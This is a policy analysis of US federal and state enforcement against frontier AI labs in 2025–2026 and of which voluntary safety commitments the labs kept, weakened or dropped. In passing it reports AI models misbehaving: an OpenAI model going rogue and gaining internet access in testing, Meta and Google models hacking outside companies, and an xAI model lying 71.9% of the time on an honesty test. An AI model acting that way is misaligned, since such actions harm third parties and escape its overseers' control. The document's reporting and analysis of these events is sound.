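Anthropic, the lab with the worst relations with the Trump administration, has received the harshest federal treatment. In June 2026, export controls forced it to shut off its two newest models for more than two weeks. OpenAI has good connections, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed it on the same day as Anthropic, and nine states have sued it. In other industries, connected firms get most of their leniency when officials decide on formal action and penalties, and the FTC's investigation has not reached that stage.

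### Actions since January 2025

The table lists the main public actions against the labs, except the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which arose from a dispute over contract terms.

| Date | Authority | Lab | Action | Did it concern safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Federal: FTC and Justice Department | Meta, Google | Antitrust trials | No |
| September 2025 | Federal: FTC | Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Orders for information about chatbots and children | Yes |
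| June 2026 | Federal: Commerce Department | Anthropic | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lifted after 18 days | Yes (hacking) |
| By July 10, 2026 | Federal: White House vetting process | OpenAI | Negotiations before the wide release of GPT-5.6 | Yes (national security) |
| October 9, 2026 | Federal: White House | All labs | Order to report and fix incidents immediately | Yes |
| October 14, 2026 | Federal: FTC | Anthropic, OpenAI | Subpoenas for documents | Yes, along with marketing and privacy |
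| October 26, 2026 | Federal: FTC | Anthropic and unnamed companies | Demands for testimony | Yes, along with marketing and privacy |
| August 2025 | State: Texas | Meta | Investigation of chatbots presented as mental health support | Yes |
| January 2026 | State: California | xAI | Demand that Grok stop making sexual images of people without their consent | Yes |
| June 2026 | State: Florida | OpenAI | Lawsuit over the safety of ChatGPT | Yes |
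| October 14, 2026 | State: eight attorneys general | OpenAI | Lawsuit for misleading users about safety | Yes |

Most of these actions concern children or hacking, and none penalizes a lab for breaking its own safety framework. The antitrust cases began in Trump's first term, and the government kept pursuing them in his second, even though both companies donated to his inauguration.

### The order against Fable 5

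In early June 2026, Trump signed an order that let federal agencies check the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developers chose to take part. Ten days later, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals without knowing its users' nationalities, so it turned off both models for everyone.

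The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. If so, the government restricted one lab's product but left a rival that was equally capable of this on sale, which would be good evidence of unequal treatment. But Anthropic only believed that the report it assessed was the basis for the order, and officials may have known more.

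They had some reason to worry about Mythos, the model behind Fable. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on June 11 that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during testing. But Fable was a more limited version, and more than 100 cybersecurity experts told the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

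The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers began to regain access the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. If the department had wanted to damage Anthropic, it could have kept the controls in force much longer.

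OpenAI had less trouble releasing its next model, GPT-5.6. It announced a wide release after negotiating with the government, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), and Altman called the process "very productive". OpenAI could settle the government's concerns before the wide release, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

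However, Anthropic had not taken the government by surprise. By its own account, it had worked with US officials for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. A better explanation that doesn't involve political connections is that GPT-5.6 came after Fable, so OpenAI and the officials had both seen what could happen if they left a dispute until after the release.

Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the libertarian R Street Institute, thought the administration's priorities had shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (quoted in R Street's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). This is an outsider's inference, but the government's decision process left plenty of room for favoritism. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes interventions against particular companies, with few published standards. Fotak and colleagues found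 that donations affected tariff exemptions under similar conditions.

But supporting Trump did not make other AI executives feel safe. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some executives who had backed his deregulation agenda called his crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

### Whom the FTC has questioned

In September 2025, in its first inquiry into chatbots, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) names most of them. Anthropic was not among the seven, probably because it doesn't allow minors to use Claude. The FTC wanted the information for a study, according to Claims Journal (2025), so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

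A more serious investigation became public a year later, on September 30, 2026, when an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating top AI labs and METR, the research group that tests their models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation started before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so that incident could not have prompted it. The labs had signed the White House accord the day before the news, as Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, but signing evidently did not protect them.

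On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The marketing documents matter because the FTC can act against companies that mislead customers. If a lab advertised a safeguard and then failed to maintain it, the FTC could treat this as deception even though the promise was voluntary.

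The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. People at other AI companies received demands too, but the agency would not name them or their employers. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) suggests that the focus on Anthropic confirms the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. That conclusion is premature, because Anthropic may be the only recipient the FTC was willing to identify.

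The publicity could still have hurt Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day. But the FTC had been planning to question top AI executives since at least the middle of the month, so the date alone is weak evidence that the agency meant to disrupt the sale.

OpenAI's connections therefore did not prevent an investigation. This is consistent with the Clean Air Act study by Heitz and colleagues, in which connected companies faced as many investigations as others but paid less in fines. Comparing the two labs will be more informative once the FTC decides whether to take either to court. If both made similar mistakes and only Anthropic faced a complaint, that would suggest favoritism toward OpenAI.

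The White House has ways to influence that decision. Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, which responds to AI incidents.

### More incidents, more enforcement

A lab with more safety incidents should face more enforcement, whatever its politics. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had serious incidents. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a system had gone rogue during testing, Trump's top technology adviser was "monitoring" the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). That sounds much milder than the order against Fable, but OpenAI's incident happened in a test, while Fable was already in public use.

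In October, Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The administration responded to what it considered a "fraudulent" use of those systems by requiring every AI company to report and fix incidents immediately. Its language was harsh, but because the requirement covered the whole industry, the episode is poor evidence that officials were singling Anthropic out.

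Google and Meta have had incidents too. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) reports that Meta's model entered a real company's systems, and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Google's model did the same. The FTC has not named either company as a recipient of the October subpoenas. Their political connections might explain this, but their incidents may have been less serious, and the FTC has said it will send more demands.

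Labs also differ in how many of their incidents they disclose. Suppose two labs each have 20 incidents, but one reports 16 and the other reports 4. If the government acts on a quarter of each lab's reports, the more open lab will face four actions and the other only one. Counting enforcement actions would then make the more open lab look more dangerous or more disliked, even though officials treated both labs' reports the same way. The new reporting requirement should reduce this problem if every lab obeys it.

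### What state cases can tell us

State action is a useful comparison because a lab's allies in Washington cannot dismiss a state attorney general or cut the office's budget. If states pursue a lab for conduct that federal agencies overlook, the lab's good record is less likely to explain the federal inaction.

The cases against OpenAI fit this pattern only partly. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight other states sued in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The October suit accuses OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. The FTC had asked OpenAI about chatbots and children 13 months earlier, but only for its study. The states have therefore gone further than the FTC on a similar issue. This could reflect federal leniency, or the FTC may need more time to build a case.

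None of the state cases in the table targets Anthropic. This is weak evidence that Anthropic behaved no worse than its rivals, because the states have concentrated on harm to children and other consumers, and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. The lack of state suits therefore does little to show whether the federal order against Fable was fair. California's enforcement of SB 53 would be a better comparison, because that law covers some of the incidents and safeguards the FTC is asking about.

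Meta and xAI have faced state action despite their ties to Trump. In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Republican, began investigating whether Meta had misled children by presenting chatbots as a source of mental health support. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January 2026 over sexual images made with Grok.

Local authorities can also be lenient for reasons unrelated to a company's federal connections. In July 2025, the health department in Shelby County, Tennessee, gave xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines at its Memphis data center, after environmental groups had complained that the company was already running turbines there without one. Musk was feuding with Trump at the time, so the county had little reason to expect that helping xAI would please the White House. It had more reason to value xAI's investment in the area.

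States are not fully independent of the federal government either. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws threatens them with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, 2025). Early in 2026, the White House stopped a Utah bill that would have made frontier labs publish safety plans. A state House committee had passed it unanimously, according to The Next Web (2026).

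Suits over children carry less risk of conflict with Washington. The White House's proposed framework for federal AI law would leave child protection and consumer fraud to the states (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*). State officials may therefore have chosen these cases partly because they were the safest to bring.

State attorneys general also have political interests. A Democratic attorney general may win votes by suing a company close to Trump. State enforcement would then be unusually strict toward connected labs, and normal federal enforcement would look lenient by comparison.

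### Cases that the government dropped

Federal agencies have dropped many cases against technology companies since Trump returned to office. *Deleting Tech Enforcement* (2025), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, tracked the investigations and lawsuits known at the time of the inauguration. By August 2025, the administration had dropped or paused about a third of them.

This count does not show that donors got special treatment. It includes cases against cryptocurrency companies, which benefited from a policy change that covered their whole industry. A better test would compare donors with similar companies that gave nothing. If the administration dropped a third of the cases in each group, donors gained no advantage.

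The Center for American Progress' *Tracking the Return on Investment of Trump’s Backers* has the same problem. It lists benefits that went to the president's supporters, so we can't learn from it how often other companies received the same benefits.

Individual cases are mixed. IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Apple and Meta Donated Millions to Trump's Ballroom* (2026) links the three companies' gifts for a new White House ballroom to federal investigations that officials later dropped. In February 2025, while Musk was working in the administration, the Justice Department moved to drop a hiring discrimination case against SpaceX. Yet the FTC took Meta to trial that April, and after the judge ruled for Meta in November, the agency announced an appeal. None of these cases concerned the safety of AI models, so they are better evidence about political connections in general than about safety commitments.

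### Did $50 million in gifts end a safety rule?

In September 2026, the news site The Lever linked gifts from technology leaders to the end of a federal AI rule. The Commerce Department had proposed the rule in September 2024, under Biden, to require AI companies to report regularly on their most advanced work. The Trump administration formally withdrew it in December 2025.

Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) summarizes The Lever's timeline. The following gifts to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, account for $44 million of the total:

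| Date in 2025 | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tools for Humanity, a company Altman co-founded | $5 million |
| March | Andreessen and Horowitz | $9 million |
| June | Musk | $5 million |
| September | Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million |

The rule was withdrawn less than three months after the Brockmans' gift, as The Lever emphasized. This timing adds very little evidence of a link between the two, because the gifts were so evenly spaced that a withdrawal in almost any month of 2025 would have come within about three months of one.

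The policy behind the rule was also gone long before the Brockmans donated. The Commerce Department had proposed the rule to carry out Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Of the itemized gifts, only the $5 million from Tools for Humanity came earlier, a few days before the inauguration according to Public Citizen. The other $39 million, or 89%, came after the revocation. Donors could still have wanted to keep him from changing his mind.

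The Lever also reviewed documents showing that AI companies had campaigned against the rule. These are better evidence of influence than the dates, because they show that the companies asked for this outcome. However, they concern lobbying by the industry and cannot establish that the Brockmans' money made a difference.

Gifts can also follow a favorable decision. Brewster (2026) reported in *Crypto Investor Twins Gave MAGA Inc. PAC $10 Million After Regulatory Win* that the crypto investors Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss gave MAGA Inc. $10 million after the administration moved to undo an enforcement action against their exchange. A gift can look like a payment if it comes before a decision or a reward if it comes after, so if both orders count as evidence of a deal, almost no timing could by itself count as evidence against one.

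The tariff study by Fotak and colleagues is much stronger evidence of political favoritism than the withdrawal of the AI rule, because the study could compare donors with non-donors. The withdrawal benefited every lab, including those that had given Trump nothing, so no such comparison is possible.

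## Which safety commitments have the labs kept, weakened or dropped?

The labs have mostly kept their promises to publish information, but they have weakened most of their promises to hold back dangerous models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened or abandoned their pause commitments, and xAI broke its limit on dishonest models a week after publishing it. In the fall of 2026, however, OpenAI stopped some of its training for 11 days, and Anthropic postponed its next big training run.

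### Two scorecards

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, report on safety, and protect model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. Nine more companies signed later, but xAI did not.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a company one point for each item that its own published documents showed it had met. OpenAI got 25 points (83%), and the average was about 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they earned 8 of a possible 48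 points (17%) and 11 of them earned none.

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof, and describing security in detail may help thieves. Meta got no points for protecting model weights, but it had less to protect because it let anyone download its Llama models.

High scores can be misleading too. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images. Every company got a point for reporting what its models can do, which it would have done anyway to attract customers.

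Small differences between labs' scores mean little, because the two researchers who separately scored every item at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about seven per company. OpenAI finished one point ahead of Anthropic and two ahead of Google.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their practices rather than their promises. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

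| Lab | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety index, winter 2025 | Safety index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F |

The two scorecards rank the labs in nearly the same order. But both rely mainly on what companies disclose, so a lab that publishes a lot will do well on either, and their agreement is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems.

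The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. One of those experts runs the campaign group Encode. Companies earn credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and for answering the institute's survey. xAI skipped the survey this time, but the survey is one of 37 indicators, so skipping it can't explain much of xAI's failing grade. Mistral, a French company that also failed, objected that the index penalizes companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls.

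A bigger problem with the index is that its grades don't show whether a lab kept its promises. Anthropic got a C+ both before and after it dropped its pause commitment, and its safety framework still received the best grade of the nine companies. A lab can break a promise and still be more careful than its rivals, so each promise has to be examined separately.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised specific safeguards for each dangerous capability, backed by the pause commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced these promises with a list of what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't promise to do alone.

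If a model could help a well-funded team of experts create a biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic thinks the industry should make it secure enough that most governments couldn't steal it. Anthropic itself promises only to apply its current protections, which are weaker than that, to a wider range of uses. It could therefore release such a model with weaker security than it believes the danger requires.

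Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one lab could make the world less safe, because careless rivals would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive. Admitting that a model was dangerous could force a ruinous slowdown, so the company felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes this remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that Karnofsky does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to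 labs' safety policies.

Kaplan's argument is serious. In Gan's model of the race between labs, one lab slowing down alone achieves only about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would. But that reduction still has value, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared. Karnofsky describes a real problem, but it is a better reason to let outsiders judge a model's capabilities than to drop the pause. Anthropic also benefits commercially from not having to stop, so neither Kaplan nor Karnofsky is a disinterested party.

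### Was it ever a firm promise?

Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old commitment had an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

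Many people had understood the commitment as binding. In the comments on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy that way. Another said people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that his own writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

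Anthropic's old promise to pause was stronger than what replaced it, even with its escape clause. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if a rival was careless. It now starts from a lower level, which it will raise only if its rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment before it had to stop a model, so the commitment was never tested.

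Anthropic still promises to delay its most powerful models in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when several labs are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite.

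In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and that sentence remains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July. The wording signals an intention, but Anthropic could consider pausing, decide against it and still have kept the commitment.

### What Anthropic kept and added

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests and security controls against model theft. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky stressed how much effort these safeguards took to develop, so by Anthropic's own account, it kept this promise even though doing so was hard. In May 2025, however, it narrowed the security standard by no longer promising protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model.

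The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff can use, and explain why it decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier lab that does this in a structured way. They disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think it is better to be honest about this than to keep a promise that exists only on paper.

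However, they note that these reports contain much the same information as the quarterly risk reports California requires. Anthropic's seemingly new promise may therefore be, in part, to publish a version of what it had to write anyway.

Anthropic has already changed one of its new promises. In February, it said that all staff with regular clearance would see the complete reports. Since July, it has promised to show them to at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with a few passages removed. The company said it was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. This is reasonable, but it means fewer people can notice if a public report leaves out something important. Other changes increased scrutiny. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of the reports and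 approve the reviewers.

### Competitor clauses at the other labs

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from commitments to pause. According to its reviewers, OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust safeguards depending on what competitors do. They thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid. They gave few details about Google DeepMind and Meta, so the evidence against those two is weaker than that against Anthropic.

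In December 2025, METR had still found conditions for halting development in all three frameworks. The labs may have changed them in the following months, but both findings could also be right about the same text, because METR recorded whether a framework contained such a condition, while the institute's reviewers judged whether it would bind the company.

A promise that depends on competitors can fail even if most labs want to keep it. Suppose three labs will each keep an expensive safeguard only as long as the other two do. If one drops it, the other two are free to drop it too, even though neither would have done so first. The same can happen if the lab that drops it never made the promise.

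Conditions can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund hope other labs will copy this, but they also worry that some will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three wanted companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. No lab offered to go first, so these statements did not replace the commitments the labs had weakened.

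### Three disputed releases

Labs and their critics have also disagreed about whether the labs followed the rules that remained. Most of the evidence on three of these disputes comes from the Midas Project, which raised or publicized the complaints, though Gallagher reports each company's reply.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

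OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. Two outside analysts, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the wording was clear. OpenAI's reading would also make the promise weak. The company says it has no robust way to measure that kind of autonomy, so it could always say that a model lacks it.

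Google's dispute concerns Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. Google promises new safety evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said it had done further evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

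A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Based on the dates and the test score, Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this newer model. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days while only its predecessor's evaluations were available. Even then, Google may have evaluated the model as promised but been slow to publish the results.

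xAI's defense is the weakest. In August 2025, it published a rule against releasing any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that honesty arguably matters more in a model that acts on a user's behalf than in one that only talks. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time and so came in just under the limit.

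xAI was also the easiest of the three to catch, because its limit was a number. OpenAI and Google could argue about what their own words meant. The institute's reviewers found that few of the thresholds in any lab's framework are numerical.

### Letting outsiders test and report

More labs now let the government test their models before release. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to reviews by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found evidence of confidential sharing with the government only at OpenAI and Anthropic.

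It's hard for the public to tell how thorough the government's reviews are. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and that only companies that might take part would see it.

Private testing has made less progress. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay outside testers, which may make the testers less willing to criticize them. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished some of their tests only after its own staff were already using the model widely. That is too late to protect the company's own systems, though such tests can still protect the public.

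Employees are another source of information about broken promises, so a lab whose staff are more afraid to speak up will appear to have a better record than it does. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblower policies. The reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company, and they thought OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's treatment of critics had not matched their policies either.

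### What the state laws require

Three states have turned some of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation.

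Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The fines are tiny for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. When Gallagher was writing, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion a year, or more than $1 million every half hour. The fines alone would rarely make it worth delaying a model, so any deterrence would have to come mostly from the publicity.

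SB 53 leaves much of a framework's content to the developer, so Anthropic could satisfy it with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published just before the law took effect. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it sorts risks into tiers without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards for each tier. Anthropic's legally binding promises are therefore vague, and California would probably have no case if the company broke its more detailed, voluntary policy but followed the compliance framework.

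Anthropic says that laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, and that it wants its main policy to focus on the dangers it considers most important. That is a fair reason for having two documents, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic promises less in the binding one. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, then committed itself to little under it.

Filing the full policy would not have preserved the pause commitment, however, because, as Gallagher notes, the laws don't stop a company from weakening its framework later. Audits won't help much either, because a lab can easily pass an audit against an undemanding framework. Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as happens in accounting. Gallagher also discusses the view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength because AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which safeguards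 are best.

### The White House accord

The five labs and Nvidia signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
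2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This requires much more of some companies than of others. Anthropic had already promised a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The institute's reviewers had found no outside audit at Google DeepMind, no board power over releases at Meta, and no oversight body at xAI. If xAI sets up all four layers, its governance will go from the weakest of the five labs to close to that of the others.

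But the accord sets no danger thresholds and doesn't require companies to pause. Auditors will check controls that each company has designed for itself. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked in much the same way, and outside certification there had no detectable effect on pollution or accidents. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves.

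Basu reported that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Every leading lab signed, whatever its politics, so signing doesn't distinguish them. How they respond when an auditor finds a problem that is expensive to fix will be more informative.

### Training that the labs stopped or delayed

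OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

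OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. This partly answers the criticism that OpenAI tested models only after its employees were using them widely.

OpenAI lost time in a close race by pausing, so the pause is good evidence that the company will stop after something goes wrong. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop before an accident, which is the purpose of a pause commitment. According to Basu, The New York Times reported during the pause that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

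On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said the delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

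Nine months after giving up its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic was delaying training on its own, which went beyond what its written policy required. This counts against the view that it dropped the promise because it never intended to hold back. The delay may have little effect, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. It also does not restore the old commitment, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time.

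### The commitments by lab

The table shows the status of each promise in early December 2026. "Kept" means that the lab followed the promise when doing so meant giving something up, except in the first row, where the promise only required publishing. "Weakened" includes promises that a lab read narrowly or ignored when they became inconvenient. "Untested" promises are still in force, but no lab is known to have given anything up to keep them.

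| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, six months late |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped (February 2026) | Weakened | Weakened, possibly dropped | Weakened | Never made for development |
| Apply promised tests and safeguards before release | Kept for chemical and biological weapons, by its own account | Weakened (GPT-5.3-Codex), which it disputes | Unclear (Deep Think) | Untested | Weakened (Grok Code Fast 1) |
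| Protect model weights | Weakened (strictest standard is now only a recommendation) | Unclear (public evidence for 2 of 3 measures in 2024) | Unclear (1 of 3) | Unclear (0 of 3) | Never made to the White House in 2023 |
| Limit military use | Kept for two uses, dropped for others | Weakened | Dropped (February 2025) | Weakened | Apparently never made |
| Let the government test models before release | Untested since renegotiation | Untested since renegotiation | New in May 2026, untested | Not among the labs with agreements in May 2026 | New in May 2026, untested |
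| Outside audits and board oversight under the White House accord | New, untested | New, untested | New, untested | New, untested | New, untested |

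## Does political strategy explain which commitments survived?

Political connections explain little of what has happened so far. Labs on both sides of the political divide weakened their pause commitments, and the lab with the worst federal relations was the one that refused to give up its military use limits. Competition better explains why labs weakened their pause commitments, but it doesn't explain that refusal. Because there are so few labs, even a perfect correlation between their political connections and the commitments they kept would be weak evidence that one caused the other.

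### How much five labs can show

Only one of the five labs, Anthropic, has been in open conflict with the administration. If politics had no effect and someone ranked the five by how well they kept a promise, Anthropic would still come first one time in five by luck. That is the strongest pattern possible in this sample, yet researchers usually want odds of 1 in 20 or less before they rule out chance. If Anthropic coming last would also have counted as a finding, the odds of getting a finding by luck would be two in five.

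Adding Microsoft and splitting the six companies into the three best connected and the three worst connected would help a little. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so the three best connected would have the three worst records by chance 1 time in 20. But it is unclear which two companies belong with Anthropic in the worst-connected group, and a researcher who picked them after seeing the results could create the pattern.

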